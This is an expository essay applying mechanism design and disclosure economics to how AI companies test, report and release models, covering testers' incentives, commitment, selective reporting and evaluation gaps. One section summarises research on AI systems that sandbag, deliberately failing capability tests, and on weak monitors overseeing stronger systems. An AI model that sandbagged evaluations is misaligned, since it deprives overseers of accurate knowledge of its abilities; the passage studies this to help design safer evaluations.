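Baliga and Sjöström's designer commits irrevocably to a rule that turns messages into outcomes, and nobody can renegotiate the result, but she sends one of the messages herself. The planner in Maskin's theory is also bound by her rule, but she has no part to play once the agents send their messages. A chief executive who answers to nobody is not bound, so she can call another meeting or ignore a procedure she has announced.

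### What an uninformed designer can contribute

At least three agents know the state. They and the designer send their messages at the same time, so hers can't depend on the state or on what they say. She can still contribute, because in equilibrium each player correctly anticipates how the others behave. Baliga and Sjöström apply this to the designer too and call it *equilibrium knowledge*. A chief executive may not know whether a particular model is dangerous but still know that her testers write "no major concerns" about every model.

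She cannot build this knowledge into the mechanism, because she designs it before anyone has settled on how to behave in it. She can use it only by sending a message. In Baliga and Sjöström's mechanism, each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number. The designer also names a whole number, along with a strategy for each agent, which is a list of what he sends in each state. The outcome then depends on how the messages fit together:

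- If the designer says that the agents report truthfully, and they all name the same state, she gets her preferred outcome for that state.
- If she says that they report truthfully, and one agent names a different state from all the others, he gets the outcome he asks for, provided that it is on a list of permitted objections. Otherwise the others' report stands.
- In every other case, the highest number wins. If an agent wins, he gets whatever outcome he named. If the designer wins, the mechanism uses her account of the agents' strategies to work out which states fit their messages, and delivers what she would choose if she knew only that.

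The chief executive with λ = 0.4 holds a model if she learns it is dangerous and restricts its release if she learns nothing. All three testers want as much delay as possible, and they write "dangerous" about every model. If she announces that they are truthful, she holds every model and earns 0. If she instead announces a high number and says that they write "dangerous" whatever the state, she restricts release and earns 6 − 8 × 0.2 = 4.4. But any tester can then get the model held by naming a higher number, and she would want to answer with a higher one still. Nobody can settle on a number, so this pooling is not an equilibrium.

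Truthful reporting is an equilibrium. If a model is safe and two testers say so, the third can get only outcomes on his list of objections, none of which he would prefer to full release of a safe model. When the chief executive could not commit, she failed with three testers like these because none of them had a reliable objection, but here she can break the uninformative equilibrium herself.

Baliga and Sjöström concede that some readers may find it too strong to assume that the designer knows the equilibrium, but they know of no good argument for exempting designers from what game theorists assume about everyone else. This seems fair for a chief executive who has read fifty reports from the same team. It is harder to accept when the team or the tests are new, because she may not know what the team's usual phrases mean.

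### Interactive monotonicity

If an uninformative equilibrium already gives the designer the outcome she would choose without further information, she has no reason to expose it. An agent then has to break it by objecting. This is a reason to permit him as many objections as possible, but permitting too many can create other bad equilibria.

Let F(T) be the designer's best outcomes, under her original odds, when she knows only that the state is in T. Let Lᵢ(*a*, θ) be the outcomes that agent *i* likes no better than *a* in state θ. For an outcome *a* that is optimal for the designer in state θ, a set of outcomes B is *acceptable* for agent *i* if it meets three conditions:

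1. B contains *a*.
2. B contains nothing that agent *i* prefers to *a* in state θ.
3. If, throughout some set of states T, an outcome *c* in B is agent *i*'s favourite within B and every other agent's favourite overall, and *c* is also in F(T), then *c* is optimal for the designer in every state in T.

Without the third condition, *c* could be an equilibrium outcome in a state where it is wrong, because neither the agents nor the designer would want to change it. The union of all acceptable sets is also acceptable, and this largest set, B\*ᵢ(*a*, θ), is the agent's list of permitted objections. To find it, one can start with Lᵢ(*a*, θ) and keep removing outcomes that violate the third condition until no remaining outcome violates it.

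*Interactive monotonicity* requires that these lists are never empty. Its second requirement applies when an outcome *a* is optimal in some state θ and belongs to F(T) for some set T containing θ. If B\*ᵢ(*a*, θ) lies within Lᵢ(*a*, θ′) for every agent *i* and every state θ′ in T, so that nobody ever gains by objecting, then *a* must be optimal in every state in T.

Given a weak assumption about unanimous agents, Baliga and Sjöström prove that the designer can implement her optimum if and only if interactive monotonicity holds. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose that it fails for some *a*, θ and T. The agents could then behave in every state in T as they do in θ. No agent would gain by objecting, and the designer would have no reason to interfere, since *a* is what she would choose without knowing the state, even though it is wrong in at least one of the states in T.

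Maskin's condition restricts the rule whenever an outcome has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Interactive monotonicity restricts it only if that outcome is also what the designer would choose if she learned nothing, so it is much easier to satisfy. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, three agents with identical preferences rank four outcomes. They always rank *d* first and *c* last, but *a* and *b* swap second and third place between the two states. The designer wants whichever outcome they rank third. This rule is not Maskin monotonic, because it drops an outcome that has risen in everyone's ranking. But the designer can implement the rule if she would choose *c* when she learns nothing.

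### Why strength of preference starts to count

Suppose a chief executive divides computing time and money among three test teams and follows the utilitarian rule of maximizing their total benefit. In one state, one team benefits twice as much as usual from everything it gets, so she would like to give it more than in the usual state. But the team wants more in both states, and doubling its benefits doesn't change how it ranks possible budgets or gambles over them. In the standard theory, any mechanism therefore has the same equilibria in both states, and none can give the team more only when it benefits more. Even *virtual implementation*, which only requires getting arbitrarily close to the wanted outcome, fails.

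Once the designer is a player, at least one player's ranking of the outcomes depends on the state, because hers does. Baliga and Sjöström show that she can implement the utilitarian rule for almost all prior probabilities if the goods are divisible, the agents' preferences are smooth and selfish, and the best division gives every agent some of every good. The same is true of many other smooth welfare functions. A designer with smooth preferences who doesn't know the state will usually choose a compromise that is wrong in every state, so she has a reason to expose pooling.

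An exception arises if one agent's utility is equally likely to be multiplied by one, two or three. The average is two, so the compromise is exactly right for the middle state, and the designer gains nothing by announcing that the agents are pooling. The exception disappears if the probabilities change slightly.

The egalitarian rule, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off agent, fails more persistently because its objective has kinks, so the compromise can equal one state's optimum over a wide range of odds. Suppose three agents have the same Cobb–Douglas preferences (a standard smooth form), and one agent's utility may double. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, implementation fails if the ordinary state is more likely than the doubled one, or less than a quarter as likely.

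Release decisions resemble the egalitarian case, because a company that chooses among three options can't fine-tune its compromise.

| Harm share λ | If she learns nothing | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Full release | Full release | Restricted release |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | Restricted release | Full release | Restricted release |
| Above 0.30 | Restricted release | Full release | Hold |

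When λ is above 0.30, and only then, the compromise differs from both of the decisions the designer would make if she knew the state. She can then implement her optimum whatever her testers want, unless everyone on the team always likes restricted release best. When λ is between 0.05 and 0.30, she can implement it only if at least one tester's ranking changes with the state.

A chief executive who binds herself to rules can find such help more easily. At λ = 0.2, without commitment, she couldn't rely on the cautious tester who prefers restricted to full release even for a safe model. Suppose that he prefers full release to a hold if the model is safe, but prefers a hold to everything else if it is dangerous. If his two colleagues say "safe" about a dangerous model, he can now object by asking for a hold. She has to grant it, although restricted release would be worth 2 to her and a hold is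 worth nothing. He would not ask for a hold if the model were safe, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone always to say "safe". She never has to impose the hold in equilibrium, but the tester must be sure that she would if he asked.

### Two testers, and a contest of numbers

When there are only two agents and they disagree, the designer has no consensus to show which of them deviated. In *Two-agent interactive implementation*, Tsugawa (2021) studied this case in Baliga and Sjöström's setting and found a necessary and sufficient condition for implementation, called the intersection property. A designer who takes part can still implement some rules that are not Maskin monotonic. But she can no longer implement the utilitarian rule in an exchange economy or resolve King Solomon's dilemma, in which two women claim the same baby and the king wants to give it to its mother without knowing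 who she is. A company that relies on two informed testers therefore loses much of the benefit of taking part.

The contest of numbers is an odd device even when there are enough testers. *The Theory of Implementation* (Corchón, 2007) recounts the economist Matthew Jackson's objection that whatever number a player considers, the next one up is at least as good and sometimes better, so a player who refuses to use inferior strategies can never choose. The contest eliminates bad equilibria by having no equilibrium at all, and nobody can say what people would do in it.

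Jackson proposed admitting only *bounded* mechanisms, in which every inferior strategy has a better alternative that is not itself inferior. According to Corchón, this is a severe restriction if players merely avoid inferior strategies, but makes little difference if they also play a Nash equilibrium. Some of the theory's results may therefore survive without such contests. A company couldn't adopt this mechanism as it stands, though, because it would have to let whichever tester wrote down the largest number decide on the release, and its leaders would have to comply even if that tester demanded full release of a model that everyone believed dangerous.

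### Keeping some promises but not others

Corchón and colleagues responded to such non-credible threats by limiting what the designer may promise. In their theory of credible implementation, she can commit to a mechanism, but the mechanism may use only outcomes that she would want in at least one state of the world. Baliga and colleagues describe the mechanism in this model as run by a well-meaning keeper who draws no conclusions from the messages.

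This is enough to defeat Maskin's energy authority. If it may use only oil and gas, it can learn nothing from Alice and Bob, because their rankings of those two fuels never change. At λ = 0.2, the chief executive doesn't want to hold a model back in either state, so the cautious tester's objection also disappears. More generally, Corchón and colleagues found that no fair rule for dividing goods is credibly implementable, and they also found negative results under weaker requirements.

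They also concluded, paradoxically, that a designer can have too much information. The energy example suggests why. If the authority thought there might be a third state in which it wanted coal, it could credibly use coal in its mechanism. Alice prefers oil to coal only in state 1, and Bob prefers gas to coal only in state 2, so adding coal would be enough to make the rule monotonic again. If the authority learned that the third state was impossible, it could no longer credibly use coal, the outcome it needs.

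Other economists have studied a designer who can commit to what she does now but not to what she does later. If a designer can commit fully, the *revelation principle* applies: any result she can get with some mechanism, she can also get by asking an agent directly what he knows, in a way that leads him to answer truthfully. The principle fails if she can later use his answer against him. Corchón mentions work on the *ratchet effect*, in which firms produce less than they could because they fear a planner will demand more in future. Similarly, a test team that finishes early may get less time for the next model.

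Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz gave the first general analysis of this problem in 2001, for a designer who faces one agent and always sees what he reports. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) summarises their result. The designer can still reach any efficient combination of payoffs by asking the agent for his private information, but she can't count on a truthful answer. In some cases she does best if he sometimes lies, so that she remains unsure.

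Doval and Skreta restore truthful answers by letting the designer choose how much she learns. In each period, the agent reports privately to a device, which produces a decision and a public message. The designer can commit to the current device but not to later ones. They prove that she loses nothing by using a device to which the agent reports honestly and whose public message is the belief she should now hold about the agent. The one extra constraint is that whatever she does later must be best for her given that belief. In their main example, a seller with two periods to sell a single good can do better by rationing it than by posting prices, because rationing reveals less about the buyer.

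A company could use the same idea. Suppose λ = 0.4 and only one tester knows whether a model is dangerous. He wants full release for a safe model and restricted release for a dangerous one. A hold would end his project, so he would rather see even a dangerous model fully released than held. If the chief executive sees his report, she will hold any model he warns her about. He therefore never warns her, and she restricts every release, which is worth 4.4 to her.

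Now suppose the tester reports to a device that sends her "caution" whenever he reports danger, and also one time in ten when he reports safety. After "caution", the probability of danger is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71. She holds the model only if that probability is above 0.75, so she restricts it instead. The tester can then report truthfully in both states, and her expected payoff rises to 7.28. Accepting the noise lets her learn more, but only if she can't open the original report.

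Baliga and colleagues suggest a still weaker form of commitment, in which the designer keeps her word unless she would gain more than some small amount by breaking it. Suppose that a company's leaders have promised to hold back dangerous models, and that they would lose 0.5 in reputation by breaking the promise. At λ = 0.2 they would gain 2 by switching to a restricted release, so they break the promise, but at λ = 0.29 they would gain only 0.2, so they keep it. Small penalties can therefore change decisions only at companies already close to holding the model back.

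### A constitution that removes options

A designer who cannot commit to how she will respond to messages may still be able to rule out some outcomes altogether. Baliga and colleagues point out that such a "constitution" can work even when third parties can't verify what the agents told her. A court or a board wouldn't need to read a company's test reports to check whether the company had released a model, but it may be unable to detect whether the company broke a promise about how to act on those reports.

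Suppose λ = 0.2 and a constitution forbids restricted release. Fully releasing a dangerous model is worth 10 − 100 × 0.2 = −10 to the company, and holding it back is worth 0. A chief executive who learns that the model is dangerous now holds it back, as society wants, although her preferences haven't changed. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Options open to the company | Safe model | Dangerous model | If tests reveal nothing | Society's payoff, truthful tests | Society's payoff, uninformative tests |
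|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Full release | Restricted release | Full release | 5.2 | −10 |
| Full release or hold | Full release | Hold | Full release | 8 | −10 |
| Restricted release or hold | Restricted release | Restricted release | Restricted release | 2 | 2 |

If the tests are truthful, forbidding restricted release gives society the best possible outcome. If they reveal nothing, the chief executive releases every model fully, and society's expected loss is 10. At λ = 0.2 she would have done this even without the constitution's ban, but at λ = 0.4 she would have chosen restricted release, which is worth 2 to society.

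The ban on restricted release also makes a test slightly less valuable to the company. At λ = 0.2, a perfect test is worth 2.4 to the company without the ban and 2 with it. If the test costs 2.2, the ban leads the company to skip a test it would otherwise run. This matters because the ban is dangerous when the company hasn't tested.

The ban does the most direct damage when λ, the share of the harm that the company bears, is very low. At λ = 0.08, restricted release of a dangerous model is worth 4.4 to the company, full release 2 and a hold 0. The company would therefore restrict the model if there were no ban, but under the ban it releases the model fully, and society loses 90 rather than 14. The ban leads to a hold only if λ is above 0.10, so whoever writes the constitution needs a rough idea of how much of the harm the company bears.

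A company might accept such a constitution voluntarily. It has no reason to if its testers would be truthful anyway, because the ban on restricted release lowers its expected payoff from 8.4 to 8. But with the cautious tester at λ = 0.2, the ban means that a warning changes the decision from full release to a hold. He prefers a hold to full release only if the model is dangerous, so the chief executive can believe his warning without any other commitment. If the team would otherwise have settled on calling every model "safe", the company's payoff rises from 6 to 8, and society's from −10 to 8.

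*Credible Reforms* (Xandri, 2016) studies a government that the public distrusts and that can commit only to limiting its own discretion. The government could keep complete discretion if the public believed that a reform had removed its temptation to break its word. Otherwise, it has to give up some discretion to win the public's trust. An AI company with a poor reputation may likewise have to accept limits that a trusted one could avoid.

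The people who limit the options can be different from the people who later choose among them. In *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, Laussel and Long (2019) model a median voter who writes a constitution to bind future politicians, whose preferences voters don't fully know at election time. A legislature or an independent board could similarly limit a developer's options, so that the limits wouldn't depend on the developer restricting itself. The developer's leaders could still blur those limits, for instance by attaching a trivial safeguard to a model and calling the release full.

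### When the agents are AI systems

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply mechanism design with the AI systems themselves as the agents. These systems may have aims of their own, and the designer knows neither those aims nor what the systems can do. A more capable system can pretend to be less capable by failing tests on purpose (*sandbagging*), but a less capable one can't fake success. The designer commits in advance to a schedule of rewards, or to a set of actions that each system may take after its evaluation.

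In the sandbagging example, the human wants the system's action *a* to match the state θ and loses (*a* − θ)² if it doesn't. The system's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², which is smallest when its action misses the state by a bias *b*. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can use evaluations to screen out misalignment, and she does as well as she would if she knew each system's ability and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, evaluations are useless, and she can do no better than permit every system the same actions.

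Bergemann and colleagues judge every mechanism by the human's payoff. This assumes that the designer wants what the human wants, which is false when the designer is a company with revenue at stake. At λ = 0.2, even if the company's mechanism made a dangerous model reveal itself, the company would still release the model with restrictions. In the sandbagging example, suppose bolder actions sell better, so the company's ideal action is θ + *k*. A mechanism that worked perfectly for the company would then leave every action *k* away from what the human wants.

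Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer can commit to its rules, and they leave robust full implementation for future work. Revenue also makes this assumption harder to maintain, because a company that has promised to restrict what a system may do has to turn down customers who would pay for the forbidden abilities. If the system can predict that the company will give in, the promised restrictions no longer affect how it behaves during testing.

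In another of their examples, a weak AI monitor chooses the rewards of a stronger system, and the designer limits which reward schedules the monitor may choose. With the right limits, the stronger system takes the human's favourite action even if the designer doesn't know how biased the monitor is. A company that wrote those limits could use the same method to get its own favourite action instead.

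## The view that disclosure and market pressure keep developers honest

The binding rules in the last section only help if somebody writes and enforces them. A more optimistic view is that developers will report their tests honestly without such rules, because outsiders will punish them if they don't. This view concerns the gap in knowledge between a company and everyone else, and assumes that the company's leaders have already learned the truth from their staff.

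There is a good case that disclosure and market pressure keep developers honest. A bank that uses an AI model to advise its customers suffers when the model gives bad advice, so it will pay more for a model it knows is safe. The bank's insurer will charge more if it can't judge the risk. Investors in the developer lose money in a scandal, and courts can award damages to people injured by a product or misled by a false claim. None of these parties has to test the model, because they can ask for the developer's results and assume the worst if the developer refuses.

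Public exposure has already led AI companies to change their behavior. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's improvements to its AI search answers after one of them suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. After the news site Vox reported on OpenAI contract clauses that barred departing employees from disparaging the company, OpenAI removed them.

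### Why silence is bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) studied a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again, the seller with the most to gain from misleading people. He assumed that it could withhold information but couldn't lie, because anyone could easily check its statements after the sale. He found that it would still reveal everything it knew about its product's quality.

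Suppose a reliable test gives each model a safety grade from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. Customers pay in proportion to the grade they expect, and each developer either publishes its true grade or says nothing.

1. If nobody publishes, customers expect a grade of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 can do better by publishing.
2. Once they publish, the average grade among silent developers is 2, so developers with a 3 publish as well.
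3. The average among silent developers is now 1.5, so developers with a 2 publish.
4. Only developers with a 1 are left, and their silence gives them away.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. It also applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller says that a box contains "at least six apples". The buyer can conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same logic, if a developer reports only that its model scored below a danger threshold, readers should suspect that the score was just below it.

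*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any of the data about his product but can't misreport it. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, he assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

If this argument holds for AI, a law against lying is enough, and developers don't need to be forced to publish. But the argument depends on several conditions, including that claims are easy to verify and that customers know the seller has the information. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check. A developer's claim that its safeguards are "robust" is also hard to check.

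Buyers also have to care about what the test measures. A bank would pay to avoid bad advice, but buyers may not pay to avoid dangerous abilities. A model that knows more virology may be more useful to a drug company as well as to a terrorist, and the drug company doesn't pay for the damage the terrorist does. If buyers won't pay more for a model without such abilities, the developer loses no sales by keeping quiet about them, and only investors, insurers and courts can punish it for doing so.

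### Why outsiders need not commit in advance

In the previous two sections, a chief executive often learned more if she could bind herself to a response before her testers spoke. But a 2017 result by Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry implies that, in an important class of cases, customers and regulators who read a system card gain nothing from binding themselves. In what the three call an *evidence game*, an agent holds verifiable evidence and shows all or part of it to a principal, who then rewards him. The agent wants the largest possible reward whatever the truth is, while the principal wants the reward to match the truth.

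In an evidence game, a developer acting as the agent can hide a bad result but can't invent a good one. Under natural conditions on the evidence, the principal gets the same outcome whether she announces rewards in advance or responds to what the agent shows her. This requires the mild assumption that an agent reveals the whole truth when hiding some of it would earn the same reward. A chief executive, by contrast, sometimes needs to make a promise with a downside for her to keep her testers honest, because they could write "dangerous" about any model.

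Customers only have to draw sensible conclusions from each system card. This helps the optimistic view, because there are too many customers for them to agree on a policy and stick to it.

### Competition and the press

Market pressure should lead companies to make their products safer as well as to report on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. The firms then bargain with it over fees, pay for extra safety training of their own, and compete for customers. Only the firms lose reputation or pay fines when accidents happen, but the provider still has some reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

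Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. By Tsoy's formulas, if two firms sell products halfway between unrelated and identical, and accidents fall in inverse proportion to safety data, each firm aims for about 15 per cent more safety than would maximize industry profit. With five firms, the excess is about 53 per cent.

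Industry profits are a low bar because they leave out what customers gain from the products. If one counts those gains too, two competing firms always aim too low for a given investment by the provider, and five firms aim high enough only if their products are fairly close substitutes. More competition can also reduce total investment in safety, because it lowers each firm's profits and therefore what the firm gains from avoiding accidents.

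The finding about competition also concerns the travel agencies, whereas a frontier developer corresponds to the provider. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every firm but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees. He also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only more ordinary failures, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, which become rarer with more training data. His model therefore supports the view that markets reward companies for avoiding everyday mistakes, but it provides little evidence about the dangers that safety frameworks are meant to address.

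Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ask whether journalists could do a regulator's job. In their model, developers choose between safe and unsafe products, and users choose whether to adopt them. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news source that is no more accurate than chance, or pay for one that identifies unsafe products with accuracy *q*. Over time, developers and users copy strategies that have done well.

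Suppose that all users follow the better source, which is accurate with probability *q*. If adoption is worth *b* to a developer and safety costs it *c*, a safe developer earns *qb* − *c* on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Safety is therefore more profitable only if *c* is less than (2*q* − 1)*b*. If the source is 90 per cent accurate, safety must cost less than 80 per cent of what adoption is worth to the developer, but at 60 per cent accuracy it must cost less than 20 per cent. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find in simulations that media can sustain safe development, but that safe development collapses if reporting is too unreliable, or if good information or safety is too expensive.

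In this model, market pressure can also weaken once nearly every product is safe, because a user then does better by adopting everything than by paying for news. If enough users stop paying, unsafe products become profitable again.

Reporters' accuracy probably varies a great deal with the kind of danger. Millions of people could see that advice to put glue on pizza was wrong. When a company keeps a biology test to itself, reporters have to rely on leaks or the system card. Better reporting doesn't always help, either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, those who hold it may disclose less if the audience has other sources, and the audience can end up worse off.

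### When nobody knows whether a test exists

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that unravelling can stop early if outsiders don't know whether a seller has any evidence. A developer with a bad result can then keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test.

Suppose that a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability *p* the developer has a test result that reveals the quality exactly. Otherwise it has nothing, and it can't prove that it has nothing. Outsiders value each model at the quality they expect. Developers then publish results above some cutoff *t* and hide those below it. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so *t* is also the average quality of the models whose developers say nothing:

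*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

The first term in the numerator comes from untested models, whose average quality is 1/2, and the second from models with hidden results, whose average quality is *t*/2. The solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a test exists | Developers hide results below | Share of developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
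|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer has tested its model, a developer whose model scored 0.05 can say nothing and have outsiders value the model at 0.41. Outsiders value a silent developer's model less as they grow more confident that it was tested, but some developers hide results even when 99 per cent of developers have them. Developers can also hide poor quality when tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that a seller who knows his good is low quality can stay silent and be mistaken for a seller whose test was inconclusive.

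Outsiders know that frontier developers run some tests, because the developers promise them in their frameworks. But outsiders often don't know whether a company also ran a particular laboratory study or let an expert attack the model for another month. Dye's argument applies separately to each of these additional tests.

Treating every silent developer as having the worst possible model would make all the tested developers publish, but it would be unfair to untested ones, whose models have an average quality of 0.5. Suppose that outsiders measure their loss by the square of their error in valuing models. With a half chance of a test, valuing silent developers' models at 0 adds 0.125 to the loss that outsiders can't avoid. Valuing them at 0.41 adds only 0.016, and no other value does better. The result from evidence games holds here too, since outsiders who could commit to a value in advance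 would choose the same 0.41 that they reach without commitment.

But Hart and his co-authors take the evidence as given. If a developer can choose whether to test, a harsh response to silence might also persuade it to run the test, so commitment could be useful after all.

### Running a test until the model passes

A developer can also publish a true result and leave out the others. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5 per cent of the time. If the developer runs it ten times, with independent errors, a dangerous model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and after 14 runs the probability is above a half.

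Suppose outsiders are 80 per cent confident that a model is safe before they see a test result. If they believe the developer ran the test once, they will conclude from a pass that the chance of danger is 1.2 per cent. If the developer actually ran the test ten times and published the best result, the chance is 9.1 per cent. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew the number of runs, but the published result looks the same in both cases. This resembles the version of Milgrom's model in which the salesman reports his most favourable data and withholds the rest.

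The arithmetic overstates the problem if a developer repeats the same test, because a model that wrongly passes once will often do so again for the same reason. But a developer can change the prompts, the model's tools, the grader and the model version between tests. It may have a good reason for each change and still stop testing once it gets a result it likes.

### Choosing the test

A developer that runs only one test and always publishes the result can still gain from choosing which test to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in 2011 and called it *Bayesian persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case and must report what he finds. Only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but by choosing the right investigation he gets a rational judge to convict 60 per cent of all defendants.

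Suppose that outsiders accept a model only if they are at least 95 per cent confident that it is safe, and that they start out 80 per cent confident. Without a test they accept no models, and with a perfect test they would accept 80 per cent of them. The developer can get more models accepted by using a test that passes every safe model and a fraction *x* of dangerous ones. After a pass, outsiders' confidence is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2*x*), which is at least 95 per cent as long as *x* is no more than about 21 per cent. At that limit, outsiders accept 84 per cent of models, and one in twenty of the accepted models is dangerous.

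| Confidence that outsiders require | Dangerous models that the developer's best test passes | All models that outsiders accept |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71% | 94% |
| 90% | 44% | 89% |
| 95% | 21% | 84% |
| 99% | 4% | 81% |

Outsiders know the test's error rate, and nobody has deceived them. But if 95 per cent is the point at which they are barely willing to accept a model, they gain nothing from the test, because they would do just as well refusing every model.

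The table also gives some support to the case for market pressure. In the worked example, light elicitation missed half the dangerous models. Passing that test would raise outsiders' confidence only to 89 per cent, so if they insisted on 95 per cent, the developer would have to test more thoroughly. Customers with high standards can therefore improve the tests, provided they understand how weak a given test is. A real developer can't set its error rate to exactly 21 per cent, but it decides how long its red-teamers get. Few readers of a system card could say how many dangerous models another month of testing would have caught.

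### What AI companies have reported

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a ranking of general ability. Users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

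To test how much a company could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulations showed that the best score rises with the number of versions, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much.

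"The Leaderboard Illusion" doesn't measure how much Meta gained from private testing, because its researchers couldn't see Meta's private scores. Many of them also worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Still, the paper's experiment with identical copies of a model shows that a company can climb the ranking through luck alone if it may discard its worse scores. Developers that run safety tests in-house have at least as much freedom to discard results, though that doesn't prove that any of them has done so.

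The evidence on safety tests is about missing results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish between testing a model before its developer adds safeguards, which measures what it can do, and testing it afterwards, which measures what it will do for an ordinary user. They looked at what companies had published, mostly about models from 2024:

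- OpenAI reported both kinds of test for its o1 model.
- Anthropic reported results for a version of Claude that rarely refused requests, but none for the model with its safeguards.
- Google's tests of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities covered only the version with safeguards.
- Meta published one sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which didn't make clear which version of Llama 3.1 it had tested.
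- DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test.

Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment to show why both kinds matter. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions to estimate four models' knowledge of chemistry, and 39 openly dangerous questions to test whether the models would help. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but answered only 55 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A company could therefore make GPT-4o look much like o1 by publishing only the knowledge scores, or make o1 look much like Claude by publishing only the compliance rates.

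These gaps may have innocent explanations. A company that has shown that its model lacks a dangerous ability may reasonably see no need to show that the model would also refuse to use it. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing for refusal would still show whether the safeguards are likely to work on later, more capable models. They did not find that companies had run the missing tests and suppressed the results, but as in Dye's model, an outsider can't tell whether a company is withholding a result or never had one.

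More recent evidence doesn't suggest that the market is closing the gaps. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite an index of AI developers' disclosure with an average score of 40 out of 100 in 2025. On one weighted measure, leading developers' score had fallen nine points in a year. The paper also describes Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and outside evaluations, but other researchers still couldn't reproduce the main safety claims.

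The index covers much more than safety tests, and companies have reasons to protect trade secrets, so a low score doesn't refute the theory of unravelling. But if withholding information hurt companies as much as the theory implies, scores would probably be higher and rising.

### Mandatory disclosure, standard tests and liability

Defenders of disclosure can accept all this and reply that market pressure needs some legal support, most obviously a duty to publish. Bowen and colleagues recommend requiring companies to give approved government bodies their results from both before and after safeguards are applied, and to tell the public at least whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, which would stop companies from reporting only the best of many runs.

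A duty to publish test results can discourage testing unless the law also requires the tests. In Dye's model with a 50% chance of a test, a developer that can choose what to disclose publishes good results and hides bad ones. If it has a result, it can expect outsiders to value its AI model at 0.59 on average. Without one, it gets 0.41, so the market rewards testing. If a developer must instead publish every result but may choose not to test, and knows no more than outsiders beforehand, it can expect 0.5 whether or not it tests. It will then skip any test that costs money unless it has another reason to want the result.

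Some results are also too dangerous to publish in full. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for research papers that make safety claims. Authors would publish their test materials where that is safe, and otherwise show them to reviewers in confidence. If they could do neither, they could mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. This would give authors a reason to disclose as much as they safely can.

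Even with disclosure, the developer chooses what to measure. Standard tests address this problem. If outsiders could require a test that misses only 5 per cent of dangerous models, and the developer could run it only once, a pass would raise their confidence that the model is safe from 80 to almost 99 per cent.

However, developers can train their models to pass a test they know well, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out a standard test of whether users can get around a model's safeguards, recommends publishing overall results but showing the detailed evidence only to affected organizations and authorized reviewers. It adds that voluntary disclosures in cybersecurity are often incomplete, and that formal reporting rules can make disclosures more specific and useful.

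Keeping the questions secret may not be enough to make scores match customers' satisfaction. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies and 51 groups of customers, in which companies chose what to improve based partly on their scores. Secret tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. Dave and colleagues offer this result as a hypothesis rather than a prediction, because they chose the numbers for what customers need and what the tests reward.

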